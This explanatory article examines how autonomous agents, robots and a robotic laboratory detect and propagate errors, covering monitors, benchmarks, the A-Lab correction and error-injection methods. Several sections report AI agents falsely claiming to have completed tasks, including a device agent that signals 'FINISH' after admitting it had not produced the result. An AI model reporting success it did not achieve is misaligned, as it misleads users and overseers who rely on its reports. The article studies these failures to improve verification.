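OmniAct's planner chooses its next step from the current image and feedback on earlier actions. When it sends a software command, such as setting a lamp to 80%, it gets a return code indicating whether the command ran. A grasp produces no such code. The robot policy, a vision-language-action model like those in PAIR, can keep moving the arm toward the basket after the bowl has fallen out of the gripper.

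A second vision model therefore checks sampled camera frames while the robot moves. If it detects a problem, the software halts the robot and returns control to the planner with a description of the failure. The check takes time, so the robot can continue a harmful movement for a moment before it stops.

After each physical action, this monitor also compares images from before, during and after the movement. It doesn't receive the command, because that could bias it toward reporting success. If the robot moves a sponge instead of a bowl, the monitor can report only that a sponge is now in the basket. The planner has to compare that report with its command to detect the error. The planner's instructions help by describing past commands as attempts and giving priority to visible changes.

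In *FRAMES*, Periasami, Luo and colleagues (2026) made the opposite choice for a simulated humanoid robot. Their monitor receives the conditions for success and failure, three camera views and data on what the robot is touching. It caught 48 of 50 failures and accepted 46 of 50 successes, and it made no mistakes in the trials where the robot might lift the wrong box. However, the simulator supplied the contact data, and they haven't yet evaluated the full system, which is meant to recover from failures.

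Shi and colleagues tested OmniAct's monitor on 20 real attempts to pick up an object and put it somewhere. It caught all ten failures but rejected two of the ten successes. False alarms are probably less harmful than missed failures, as they were in Hu and colleagues' planner tests. Catching all ten failures is encouraging, but a monitor that misses a quarter of failures would still catch ten out of ten about 6% of the time (0.75^10).

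The ten failures may also have been easy to see, since in some of them a person took the object away. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 recorded robot attempts from 14 sources. The best model had a balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on successes and on failures, of 0.77. OmniAct's monitor would score 0.90 by the same measure on its 20 trials. The models did well when the outcome depended on which object had moved, but none scored above 0.60 on assembly work, where success can depend on whether a peg is fully seated. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to judge the attempt a success.

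Return codes have a different weakness. They can confirm that a lamp command ran, but not that the planner chose the right lamp or brightness. A few codes carry more information, such as the error PAIR's washing machine returns when its door is open, but most don't indicate whether the command served the task.

Even if every action passed its check, the task could still be incomplete. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) found that robot agents often declared success despite visible failures, and concluded that an agent needs checks on the whole task as well as on single actions.

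### No runs without the monitor

Shi and colleagues report that OmniAct recovers better from disturbances, but they don't give a recovery rate, such as the share of dropped objects that the robot picked up again and delivered. They also don't report results for OmniAct without the visual monitor. The other systems differ from OmniAct in planning and memory as well as monitoring, so the comparison can't show how much the monitor contributes.

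OmniAct removed only one component in its tests, a separate memory store for lasting preferences and lessons from failures. The rest of the memory keeps summaries of past events. The test buried an early instruction, such as "no sugar", under hours of unrelated records and then made a request that seemed to conflict with it, such as one for something flavored. With the full memory, the agent satisfied both the instruction and the request in 86.7% of tool-use cases, 66.7% of home-assistant cases and 80.0% of robot-arm cases. Without the separate store, the figures were 56.7%, 46.7% and 66.7%.

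These results show that the store helps an agent remember what a user wants, but not whether it helps a robot recover from a dropped bowl. The store could even spread errors. Whenever the monitor reports a failure, the system records a cause and a remedy for later tasks, so a false alarm would leave a note explaining a failure that never happened. Ren and colleagues found that wrong notes can do real harm in later tasks.

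### When the check shares the fault

A check is much less useful if the fault that causes an error also affects the check. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, a review of AI systems that act in the physical world, illustrate this with a hypothetical mobile robot:

1. An impact shifts the robot's camera mount, so the software places an obstacle farther from the planned path than it really is.
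2. The planner chooses a route that passes too close to the obstacle.
3. As the robot turns, the obstacle leaves the camera's view, so the planner keeps relying on the old, wrong estimate.
4. The collision monitor uses the same estimate and accepts the route.

The monitor could work as designed and the robot could still hit the obstacle. A second camera on the same mount wouldn't help, because it would have shifted too. A camera mounted elsewhere, or a proximity sensor that doesn't depend on the mount, could reveal the problem, but the robot would still have to receive the warning early enough to stop.

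The cost of a shared fault is easy to calculate. Let *e* be the share of actions with an error, *s* the share of those errors that also blind the check, and *m* the share of the remaining errors that the check misses:

undetected errors = *e* × [*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*]

If 10% of actions go wrong and the check misses 5% of errors, then 0.5% of actions contain an undetected error, provided that no fault affects both the action and the check. If a fifth of the errors also prevent the check from detecting them, the figure rises to 2.4%. Making the check perfect on all other errors would lower it only to 2.0%, so a more accurate model would help much less than separate evidence.

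Adding more models also has limited benefit. When Navasardyan and colleagues had their three strongest models vote on each attempt, balanced accuracy rose only from 0.76 to 0.78. If the models' errors had been independent and equally common on successes and failures, the vote would have scored about 0.83. Voting also roughly tripled the cost.

OmniAct removes one source of shared error by hiding the planner's command and reasoning from the monitor. In *Know Your Body* (2026), the verifier similarly doesn't receive the planner's account of its own success. But OmniAct's monitor and robot policy use the same queue of recent camera frames. A smeared lens or delayed frame could make the policy miss the bowl and prevent the monitor from detecting the miss. In their survey, Chen and colleagues warn more generally that a verifier may depend on the same evidence as the system it checks.

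### Phones, computers and a simulated home

A software benchmark can check results independently by reading the final state of each device. *DEVICESWORLD* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) does this for 6,140 tasks across Android phones, Linux computers and a simulated home with devices such as lights, heaters and washing machines. It doesn't include a robot, but its tasks depend on the same kind of handoff. For example, an agent may have to read a verification code on one phone, find a contact on another and submit both in a browser on a computer.

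After each run, rule-based verifiers inspect the files, messages, browser pages and appliance settings that the task required. The task succeeds only if every condition holds. For interactions sensitive to runtime conditions, Li and colleagues checked during construction that the verifiers accepted the intended result and rejected missing or wrong ones.

They ran five agents on a fixed selection of tasks, with at most 50 steps per task:

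| Agent | End-to-end success | Share of failed runs that were false completions |
|---|---|---|
| UFO³ (using GPT-5.5) | 12.5% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.0% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.0% | 61.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.5% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 9.5% | 38.1% |

UFO³ divides a request among separate agents for each device. The published percentages fit a selection of 200 tasks, so its lead over GPT-5.5 alone is probably a single task. No agent completed a task that involved a phone, a computer and the simulated home together. Li and colleagues caution against blaming coordination alone for this, since some runs failed because of ordinary difficulties with a single device, such as finding the right button.

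Overall, 58.3% of the failures were false completions, and in the rest the agent ran out of steps or time. If every successful run ended with a claim of success, about 82% of those claims were false. For the robots in ROSWORLD, the figure was about 14%. Newer models and easier tasks may explain part of the difference, but the ROSWORLD agents also received a new screenshot after every round. In DevicesWorld, an agent sees the state of the home devices only if it asks for it.

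About 28.7% of the failed runs met at least one of the task's conditions, which Li and colleagues present as evidence that many agents fail after making real progress. But more than 70% met none, so "mostly completed" describes few of these failures. On average, failed runs met about 13% of their conditions, far below the share of subtasks that OmniAct completed in its failed runs. The two measures differ, though, because the verifiers mainly check final results. An agent that finds the right verification code but never submits the form may get no credit for finding it.

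Many of the stalled runs stopped before any wrong information could spread. In one, the agent had read a policy and a spreadsheet on the computer but never began to update the file there, because it couldn't find the right time in the phone's calendar.

### The right result on the wrong device

Return codes would have been little help with the most common kind of false completion. In 45.1% of cases, the file, record or device setting existed but was wrong, for example because a spreadsheet lacked a field or a scheduled task was incomplete. Li and colleagues found that agents often checked only that a file existed or a command had run, without reading the contents.

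In other runs, the agent confused the device that supplied the information with the one meant to receive the result. One kind of task required a note on the second phone, but the agent kept working on the first, where it had found the information. The note could be accurate but useless to someone looking for it on the second phone. This was a minor cause of failure overall. It was most common for Claude Opus 4.8, where it accounted for 11.0% of false completions, or about 12 runs.

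Li and colleagues suggest that, as a run gets longer, an agent can start treating the device it used most recently as the intended one. In a system like UFO³, the planner can also assign the wrong device at the start. The agent for that device then carries out its instructions correctly and reports that it has finished, so the planner receives no sign of the mistake.

Information can also get lost when a device agent reports back to the planning software. In some UFO³ runs, a device agent stated that it had not created the required result but still ended with the signal "FINISH". Based on that signal, the planning software marked the subtask as complete.

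To prevent such failures, Li and colleagues recommend that agents list every required output and confirm each one on its device before finishing. The list would have to come from the user's original request. If the agent wrote the list from its own records after confusing the two phones, it would check the first phone, find the note there and wrongly confirm that the task was done.

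## An autonomous laboratory and its disputed discoveries: the A-Lab

The verifiers in DevicesWorld could check an agent's work because Li and colleagues had specified the right result for every task. A laboratory that tries to make new materials has no correct results to check against, so it can misread its results and publish the mistake as a discovery.

Critics argue that this happened at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days. Other chemists replied that none of them was new. *Nature* published a correction in January 2026, and the article is now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*. Its abstract now reports 36 compounds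 and no longer describes them as novel.

### From a database to a published count

The A-Lab makes powders such as metal oxides and phosphates by mixing simpler powders and heating them. Szymanski and colleagues describe a chain of steps:

1. Researchers choose targets from the Materials Project, a database of computed crystal structures. They look for compounds that should be stable, or nearly so, and that don't appear in a large database of crystals known from experiments.
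2. Software proposes up to five recipes for each target, based on published recipes for similar materials. Another model sets the temperature.
3. Robots weigh and mix the ingredients, heat them and grind the product.
4. A machine measures how the product scatters X-rays, and software estimates which compounds it contains.
5. If the target makes up more than half of the product, the search for a recipe ends. If not, planning software uses the result to choose another recipe.

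The X-ray step passes information from the physical side to the digital side. The planning software works from a list of compounds and their estimated amounts, so it can only be as accurate as that list.

A crystal scatters X-rays strongly at particular angles, which gives each compound a pattern of peaks. At the A-Lab, a neural network selected compounds whose patterns seemed to match the sample's. In the next step, called Rietveld refinement, a second program calculated the pattern that this mixture should produce and adjusted details such as the spacing of the atoms to fit the measured pattern as closely as possible. Because the second program started from the compounds that the network had selected, it could not detect some of the network's mistakes.

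### Peaks that the answer didn't explain

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 materials: the original 41 and two that the A-Lab's researchers had obtained by regrinding and reheating samples by hand. The A-Lab's own data classed 36 of these as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the product. Leeman and colleagues found at least one problem with 35 of the 36 successes:

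| Problem | Materials affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed compound fits the X-ray pattern very poorly | 18 |
| The analysis used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| A known disordered version exists, and nothing shows that the new ordered version was made | 24 |
| The compound was correctly identified but already known | 3 |

One of the poor fits was an oxide of barium, zirconium and tin. Its measured pattern had several clear peaks that the proposed compound couldn't produce. Leeman and colleagues could explain them with two known compounds and two of the starting ingredients, which suggests that the reaction hadn't finished.

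Software can miss a wrong identification if it relies on one number for the overall fit. A completely unexplained peak may mean that the whole identification is wrong, but it may worsen that number no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does.

### Order and disorder in Mg₃NiO₄

The most common problem is that a disordered version of the compound was already known. The clearest example is Mg₃NiO₄, an oxide with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. Both metals occupy the same kind of position in the crystal. Nickel fills a quarter of these positions in a fixed, repeating pattern when the crystal is ordered, whereas the two metals are scattered over them at random when it is disordered.

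Chemists have studied disordered mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide for many years. The Materials Project contains only ordered structures, because its calculations need a whole atom at each position and can't use one that is three-quarters magnesium. It therefore listed an ordered version of Mg₃NiO₄, which looked like a compound that nobody had made.

The ordered version should produce an extra X-ray peak at about 21.1 degrees, but Leeman and colleagues point out that the measured pattern has no such peak. The size of the crystal's repeating unit gives another clue. It is 4.2140 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter) in magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in nickel oxide, and in a random mixture it falls roughly on a straight line between the two. The A-Lab's structure file gives 4.2031, so

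nickel share = (4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

This is very close to the expected quarter. The sample apparently contained the right metals in the right proportions, but in the random arrangement that chemists already knew.

Both software and people played a part in counting such samples as successes. When the automatic fit was poor, Szymanski and colleagues analyzed the pattern by hand, and if they suspected disorder, they tried a disordered version of the target. The file for Mg₃NiO₄ contains a disordered structure, although the predicted structure was ordered.

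### A success at every later stage

A missing peak could reveal the problem with Mg₃NiO₄, but there was almost no such sign for Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃, an oxide of tin, antimony and lead. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays so similarly that the ordered and disordered versions of the compound have nearly identical patterns. Chemists had already described the disordered version in the 1980s.

If the A-Lab made the known version, as Leeman and colleagues think likely, the mistake began before the experiments. The Materials Project had no disordered structures, so the known compound was missing and its ordered version was treated as a new target. Recipes based on similar materials would probably work just as well for the known compound. The robots could then carry out a recipe perfectly, and the X-ray software could find a good match for the target. Once the target appeared to make up more than half of the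 powder, the search would end and the compound would be counted among the 41 discoveries.

A false success is harder for the A-Lab to correct than a false failure, because the lab stops after a success instead of trying other recipes and collecting more evidence, as it does after a failure.

Szymanski and colleagues used the published success rate as evidence that calculations can effectively identify new materials that a laboratory can make. They also found that recipes from the literature worked more often when the target closely resembled known materials, and took this as support for choosing ingredients by similarity. The same result would appear if some of the products were the known materials themselves.

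Misidentified by-products could affect other targets too. The A-Lab keeps a database of the reactions it has observed, 88 in this campaign, and uses it to skip recipes that should lead to a known failed result. This can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%, but one wrong entry could rule out a good recipe. There is no evidence that this happened, and Szymanski and colleagues maintain that the software generally identifies the main compound in a sample reliably.

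### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the project's leaders, answered the early criticism on LinkedIn in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), he provided further data to support his argument that the identifications were correct. He accepted that a person could analyze the patterns better, but wrote that the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. The team also argued that the compounds were "new to the A-Lab", meaning its software hadn't trained on them. Leeman and colleagues responded that this definition made the phrase "novel materials" in the A-Lab paper's title highly misleading.

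The correction changed the counts:

| | As first published | As corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | 58 | 57 |
| Made by the A-Lab | 41 (71%) | 36 (63%) |
| Inconclusive | 0 | 4 |
| Not made | 17 | 17 |
| Recipes that produced their target | 37% of 355 | 30% of 353 |
| Made, including two finished by hand | 43 (74%) | 38 (67%) |

Four of the original 41 are now inconclusive because other known compounds could explain their patterns, and another is no longer among the targets. The 36 that remain after the correction differ from the 36 that Leeman and colleagues assessed, which included the two finished by hand.

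Szymanski and colleagues report that, for each of the remaining 36, a manual analysis gave a satisfactory fit only when it included the target. They also withdrew much of their claim to novelty. The first version of the paper stated that, to the best of their knowledge, no one had previously reported synthesizing 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected version acknowledges earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many targets.

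Part of the remaining dispute is about definitions. The corrected article states that a partly disordered version of a target counts as a success, and Mg₃NiO₄ is still one of the 38 successes. The two sides seem to largely agree about what was in that sample, but not about whether it was the predicted material. Leeman and colleagues had already rejected this definition because disorder can change a material's magnetic, electrical and catalytic properties.

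They also dispute many of the identifications. In their view, the A-Lab made only three of its targets as predicted, and other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. However, they had to reconstruct the X-ray data from published graphs, and for many compounds they proposed alternatives without a full analysis. Their work is therefore stronger evidence that the original claims were unproven than of what each powder contained.

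Nobody disputes that the robots made and measured hundreds of samples without constant human control, although people loaded supplies, cleaned sample holders and dealt with hardware faults. Leeman and colleagues call this automation impressive.

The copy of the corrected article in PubMed Central, a public archive, still has a one-sentence summary that uses the old count and credits the A-Lab with discovering 41 novel compounds.

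### How newer laboratories check their results

The 2023 results are a poor guide to how autonomous laboratories identify materials today. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes newer software from Ceder's group that searches for every combination of known compounds that could explain an X-ray pattern. If several fit well, the software reports and ranks them all, so a person can see that the pattern is ambiguous.

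In a test on 20 mixtures of commercial powders with known contents, Dara identified every ingredient, with no extras, in 18 mixtures from two-minute scans and in all 20 from eight-minute scans. As with the ten failures that OmniAct's monitor caught, the sample is too small for a perfect result to rule out a fair number of mistakes. Simple mixtures are also easier to analyze than reaction products. On 20 products from the A-Lab, Dara's top answer accounted for every peak in 15 patterns, compared with 16 for a human expert who had seen Dara's suggestions. An answer that accounts for every peak may still be wrong.

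Several recent projects therefore add human checks. *The Precursor Genome* (Walters, McDermott and colleagues, 2026) describes 1,035 reactions at the A-Lab. Researchers confirmed or rejected Dara's answers and redid analyses they thought were wrong. Two experts then independently scored the result for each scan, and a third settled disagreements. These checks should catch patterns with unexplained peaks. But the reviewers started with the software's answer, which may have made them less likely to think of another compound that fitted equally well.

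*What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) addresses that weakness more directly by having a diffraction specialist validate the automatic results from its 240 syntheses and compare them with alternative explanations. In *Predicting solid-state reaction onset temperatures from high-throughput pairwise synthesis* (2026), which also used the A-Lab, Dara proposed an identification and human experts made the final one.

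The timing of the check also matters. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (2026), AI agents used Dara's best-fitting answer while the experiments were running, and researchers inspected all the patterns by hand afterwards. This inspection protects the published results, but a wrong answer could still have led the agents to waste experiments. The agents did receive a measure of how well each answer fitted, which conveyed some of the uncertainty that a bare list of compounds would have omitted.

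### Tests that could have exposed the problem

Independent analysis of the same X-ray patterns exposed the problem soon after publication, even with data taken from graphs, so it would almost certainly have done so beforehand. The analysts would have needed to look for the known compounds that best explained each pattern, ideally without being told the target. Checking 41 claimed successes would have been a small job compared with running 355 robotic experiments.

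Before claiming any discoveries, researchers could have tested the A-Lab's methods with blind samples of known compounds. They could have prepared disordered materials by hand, mixed them in with the robot's samples, and given the software the ordered versions as targets. Any reported discovery among the hand-prepared samples would have been false. Even if the system had handled half of such materials correctly, five samples would have revealed at least one mistake about 97% of the time (1 − 0.5^5). The researchers would have had to decide in advance that a disordered version didn't count as the target, so the argument about definitions would have come early enough to affect the count.

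Neither test could have shown which version of the tin, antimony and lead oxide the A-Lab had made. An independent analyst could have reported only that the old and new structures fit the X-ray pattern equally well, and the proportions of the elements are the same in both. Telling them apart would have required another method, such as neutron diffraction, which can distinguish some metals that scatter X-rays almost identically.

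## Planting an error and measuring its effects

Blind samples would have tested the A-Lab's software on powders whose contents the researchers already knew. Error injection applies the same idea to an agent by planting a known mistake in one of two matched runs. This takes more work than counting errors in ordinary runs, but those counts can make errors appear to propagate when they don't.

### Counting errors that follow errors

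Zeng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ReCAPA*, built an agent for simulated household tasks and games, and proposed two measures of how errors spread during a run. The first, the Error Propagation Rate, compares the chance of an error *k* steps after an earlier error with the chance *k* steps after a correct step:

EPR(*k*) = P(error at step *t* + *k* | error at step *t*) − P(error at step *t* + *k* | no error at step *t*)

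If an agent errs 50% of the time three steps after an error and 10% of the time three steps after a correct step, its EPR(3) is the difference, 0.40. In OmniGibson, a household simulator, EPR(10) was 0.082 for the ReCAPA agent, around 0.3 for GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5, and above 0.45 for Claude Sonnet 4.

The second measure, the Propagation Attenuation Coefficient, describes how quickly the risk of another error declines after an error. It is the negative of the slope of a line fitted to the logarithm of P(error at step *t* + *k* | error at step *t*) against *k*. A value of zero means the risk doesn't decline. In AI2-THOR, as task length rose from 20 to 140, the coefficient fell from 3.1 to 2.0 for ReCAPA, from 3.2 to 1.0 for the planning system LLaMAR, and from 2.6 to 0.0 for the model IDEFICS-2. ReCAPA's advantage over LLaMAR therefore appears only in longer tasks. The values are more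 useful for comparing agents than as literal rates, since a value of 3.1 would mean the risk fell by about 95% with every step.

### Hard tasks can look like propagation

Suppose an agent errs on 5% of steps in easy tasks and 50% of steps in hard tasks, and half of its tasks are of each kind. Within each task, the errors are independent, so no error causes another. Overall, the agent errs on 27.5% of steps, and

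P(later error | error) = (0.5 × 0.05² + 0.5 × 0.50²) / 0.275 ≈ 0.46

P(later error | no error) = (0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.50 × 0.50) / 0.725 ≈ 0.21

The Error Propagation Rate is about 0.25, even though no error causes another. About 91% of the errors occur in hard tasks, so an error suggests that the task is hard and that more errors will probably follow. The rate is the same however far apart the two steps are, so the attenuation coefficient is zero, which would make the agent look as if it never recovers.

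When errors are independent within each task and the tasks are equally long, the rate depends only on how error rates vary between tasks:

EPR = variance of the tasks' error rates / [*m* × (1 − *m*)]

where *m* is the average error rate. A more skilled agent can therefore have a lower EPR without being any better at containing its errors. If the agent made half as many errors on both kinds of task, its EPR would fall from 0.25 to 0.11. ReCAPA's low figure may partly reflect this, but skill alone may not explain it. The agent completed 50.6% of the OmniGibson tasks and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 42.6%, which is a small difference compared with the gap in their EPRs.

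The measured effect of an error also depends on how each step is scored. Zeng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it breaks a rule of the task or departs from a reference solution. If a shopping robot misreads 14th Street as 11th, they would count every later step towards the wrong order as an error. Under the scoring that Sinha and colleagues used for running totals, only the misreading would count. Comparing steps with a reference could also make a different but valid route look like a spreading error, since the agent could depart from the reference for many steps in a row.

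A narrower count avoids some of these problems. *EmbodiedMemory-Bench* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent a record of earlier events in a simulated home, then a task that depends on them. In one example, a book moves from a bed to a box and then to a desk, so an agent that looks on the bed is using an outdated location. The benchmark's Error Recurrence Rate counts such actions, repeats of attempts the agent knows have failed, and violations of patterns it should have learned. It divides this count by the number of decisions that depended on memory, with a maximum of one per task.

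Of 400 sampled failures, 61.3% began when a model acted on a memory that its own history contradicted. This links a specific false belief to a specific action, which EPR doesn't do, but it doesn't show how many of those runs would have succeeded if the memory had been correct.

### Matched runs

Error injection separates the effect of an error from the difficulty of the task because researchers decide which runs contain the error. They run each task once with the error and once without it, so hard tasks are equally common in both groups.

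Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, planted errors in the information given to groups of language-model agents that answer questions together. They tested six arrangements, including a chain, a debate and a vote. They used pairs of runs with the same question, model and settings, and changed a small detail, such as a date or a quantity, in one run of each pair. Their benchmark, ErrPropBench-10, has 1,500 questions from ten sources, on subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire.

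Another language model then compared each agent's inputs and outputs across the two runs. It scored the differences from 0 to 1 on four scales, including factual errors and invented claims. From these scores, a method called REPA estimates two responses for each agent:

input change = *A* × (planted change and changes in earlier agents' messages)

output change = *M* × input change

*A* and *M* are tables of weights. *A* describes how changes elsewhere alter the agent's input, and *M* describes how the agent's output then changes. Yu and colleagues fitted both tables on one set of questions and tested them on another. To predict the effect on the final answer, REPA multiplies the weights along each path that a message takes and adds up the products.

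In a simplified, invented example, three agents work in a chain and the first receives a planted error of size 1. The first agent passes on 80% of the change it receives, the second 50% and the third 90%, so the final answer changes by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. If the third agent also reads the first agent's message directly and gives both messages equal weight, its input changes by the average of 0.4 and 0.8, or 0.6, and the final answer changes by 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. The final change is larger because part of the error bypasses the second agent, which reduces it the most.

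Yu and colleagues compared REPA with a direct regression, which predicts the final change from the planted change without accounting for the agents in between. The rank correlations below measure how well each method ordered the test conditions by the size of the effect, where 1 is a perfect ordering. The questions came from the HotpotQA dataset and require combining facts from several documents.

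| Model | Rank correlation, REPA | Rank correlation, direct | Average error, REPA | Average error, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

REPA was much better than direct regression at ranking the effects, with a mean rank correlation of 0.84 compared with 0.47, but only slightly better at predicting their size. Across the ten parts of ErrPropBench-10, REPA's mean rank correlation was 0.81, and the values for individual parts ranged from 0.50 to 0.93.

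Part of REPA's advantage over the direct regression may come from accounting for where the error entered. An error in the information that all the agents shared lowered average accuracy by 16 to 27 points, depending on the model, compared with about 2 to 4 points for an error given to a single agent. The direct regression pooled both kinds of error and might have done considerably better with the same information as REPA. The model that scored the differences also received a label for the planted error, so its scores weren't fully blind, although it was instructed not to treat the label as evidence.

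The method was still useful. When Yu and colleagues gave retrieved documents to one agent chosen with REPA, average accuracy was 19 points higher than with no documents, and the amount of text processed was 16% higher.

All of this work is on text-only question answering, and REPA's approach may not carry over easily to a robot. REPA assumes that doubling a change doubles its effect, but the harm from a robot pressing the wrong key, such as Y instead of U, depends on the state of the program.

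### Errors in an agent's own history

Sinha and colleagues also injected errors by editing the running totals in models' histories, and the models made more mistakes after seeing wrong answers in their own past. The comparison with an entirely correct history is important because a long history can lower accuracy even if it contains no errors. Very large models were almost perfect at turn 100 with a correct history, but planted wrong answers still lowered their accuracy, so the length of the history can't explain the drop for those models.

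Telling models to recheck their total at every turn didn't solve the problem. Gemma 3 models improved at first, but the checks filled up their context and their accuracy collapsed sooner. Qwen3 models that reason at length, which weren't affected by planted errors, gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for this pattern in existing records of failed agents. They estimate that about 48% of failures resemble it in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, 33% in the online shopping tasks of WebShop, and 20% in GAIA, a set of research questions. These estimates are weaker evidence than the experiment because they come from reading descriptions of failed runs, with no matched runs for comparison.

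A later test, *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), inserted blocks of text while models processed a series of items and kept a written count. The blocks harmed the count far more than they harmed the processing of individual items. A value that an agent carries from step to step, such as a count or a location, may therefore be especially vulnerable. The study points out that related work lacked a comparison with irrelevant text of at least the same length. Without that comparison, researchers could mistake an effect of extra text for an effect of the error.

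### Wrong outputs from tools

An agent may also take a false result from a tool, such as an object detector, and build on it. *ToolGate* (2026) examined agents that answer questions about images using tools, and had them commit to an answer before and after each tool call. In 309 cases, the first answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, and the agent's answer became wrong in 43 of these (13.9%). Agents therefore usually kept a correct answer, but if each wrong output had the same independent chance of overturning it, the answer would survive five of them only 47% of the time (0.861^5).

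These errors arose naturally, and there was no matched call with a correct output. Some of the 43 answers might have changed anyway.

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Extensible Embodied Capabilities with Tools*, found that tools helped agents that control simulated and real robots a great deal overall. On three real tasks, including clearing a desk, eight models never succeeded in ten attempts without tools, but succeeded in four to nine with them. When agents with tools failed in simulation, one cause was "tool-induced bias", a label that suggests the tool had misled the agent. It accounted for as many as 56.5% of failures for one small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, in object-handling tasks.

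In two sets of household tasks, 47% and 43% of failures involved the opposite problem, an agent that ignored a tool's output. Training agents to distrust their tools could therefore replace one kind of failure with the other. The figures are shares of failed runs, so they don't measure how likely an agent is to adopt a wrong output when it receives one.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have planted a perception or location error in a physical or simulated robot and followed it into the agent's digital actions. Hu and colleagues planted false reports of completed robot commands, but measured only the effects on further robot commands. *EgoBench* (2026), which tests agents on first-person video, lists misread images as one cause of failed tool use, but it classifies errors that occurred naturally.

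*OmniSmartHome* (2026) removed errors instead of planting them. It gave a smart-home agent the true positions of people and sounds from a simulator, in place of estimates from vision and audio models. The share of goals the agent got right rose from 47.1% to 51.1%. Perception errors had therefore lowered this share by about four percentage points, and most of the agent's failures had other causes.

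The closest match is a purely digital experiment in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026). Software intercepted an agent's first request to a simulated service and replaced one detail with a valid but wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London in a weather query. The agent then received the weather for Manchester and continued. Across 1,085 matched pairs from seven models, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%.

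In 286 pairs, only the run with the planted error went wrong, and in 47, only the clean run did. Those 47 pairs show how much the results vary by chance, because a planted error should rarely help. In 135 of the 286, the agent never repeated the request with the right detail and also reported values that the correct data didn't support. In 39 others, it refused to answer.

The result depended heavily on how Gurram scored the answers. The 22-point increase came from software that recalculated the correct data and compared it with the agent's requests and answer. A panel of three language models, which saw only a description of the task, gave an increase of 2.5 points. A simple word match gave a decrease of 3.2 points, since an answer about the wrong city can still contain words from the description.

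Gemini 2.0 Flash showed an increase of only 0.6 points, but it sent no request in 165 of its 175 injected runs, so there was usually nothing to corrupt. It was wrong about 95% of the time with or without the injection. A robot that always gets stuck before it reaches the website would appear equally robust.

Gurram's agents also had a better chance of noticing the error than a robot that misreads a street sign. They had asked for London, so they could have noticed that the reply didn't match their request, whereas the website's reply to the robot matches its misreading.

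### A test with a false store location

The shopping task from the start could serve as such an experiment. In this invented example, a simulated robot stands outside the 14th Street branch of the hardware chain and has to order a kettle for pickup there. Researchers prepare 100 matched pairs of runs, with a different street scene for each pair. In one run, the location software reports the true street, and in the other it reports a nearby street with another branch. Both runs use the same model, starting position, website and step limit. Software with access to the true location checks the order and the agent's final report.

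| Outcome | True location | False location | Effect of the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct result | 80 | 30 | −50 points |
| False completion | 5 | 55 | +50 points |
| Admitted failure | 15 | 15 | 0 points |

The planted error increases false completions but does not increase admitted failures. In each group, 85 runs end with a claim of success. That claim is false in 5 runs (6%) with the true location and in 55 runs (65%) with the false location.

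Equal totals don't mean that the same 15 scenes produced admitted failures both times. The pairs could break down like this:

| Result with true location | Correct with false location | False completion with false location | Admitted failure with false location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (80) | 28 | 47 | 5 |
| False completion (5) | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Admitted failure (15) | 1 | 4 | 10 |

In five pairs, the agent succeeded with the true location but, when given the false one, noticed a problem and reported that it had failed. Its checks partly worked in these pairs, which the totals would not show. In 28 pairs, it reached the right result despite the false location, perhaps because it read another sign before paying.

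The pairs also show how precise the estimate is. With the false location, 51 pairs gain a false completion and one loses it. The standard error of the 50-point effect is

√(51 + 1 − (51 − 1)² / 100) / 100 ≈ 0.052

so a 95% confidence interval runs from about 40 to 60 points.

This is the effect of an error once it has occurred, and the overall rate of false completions also depends on how often the robot misreads its location. If it does so on 4% of trips, and natural misreadings have the same effect as planted ones, false completions would occur on 0.96 × 5% + 0.04 × 55% = 7% of trips. Eliminating the misreadings would lower that rate only from 7% to 5%.

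### Choosing a realistic error

Natural misreadings may not have the same effect as planted ones. If researchers told the robot that it was in another country, it would probably notice. A nearby street with a similar name would be a better error to plant, ideally one taken from a log of the robot's real mistakes. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several programs, plants some types of hazard only if they already occur in the underlying data, and at no more than twice their natural frequency. Only distracting events qualified, while outdated documents and people with more than one name did not. This rule keeps a test realistic, but it would exclude rare errors that do serious harm.

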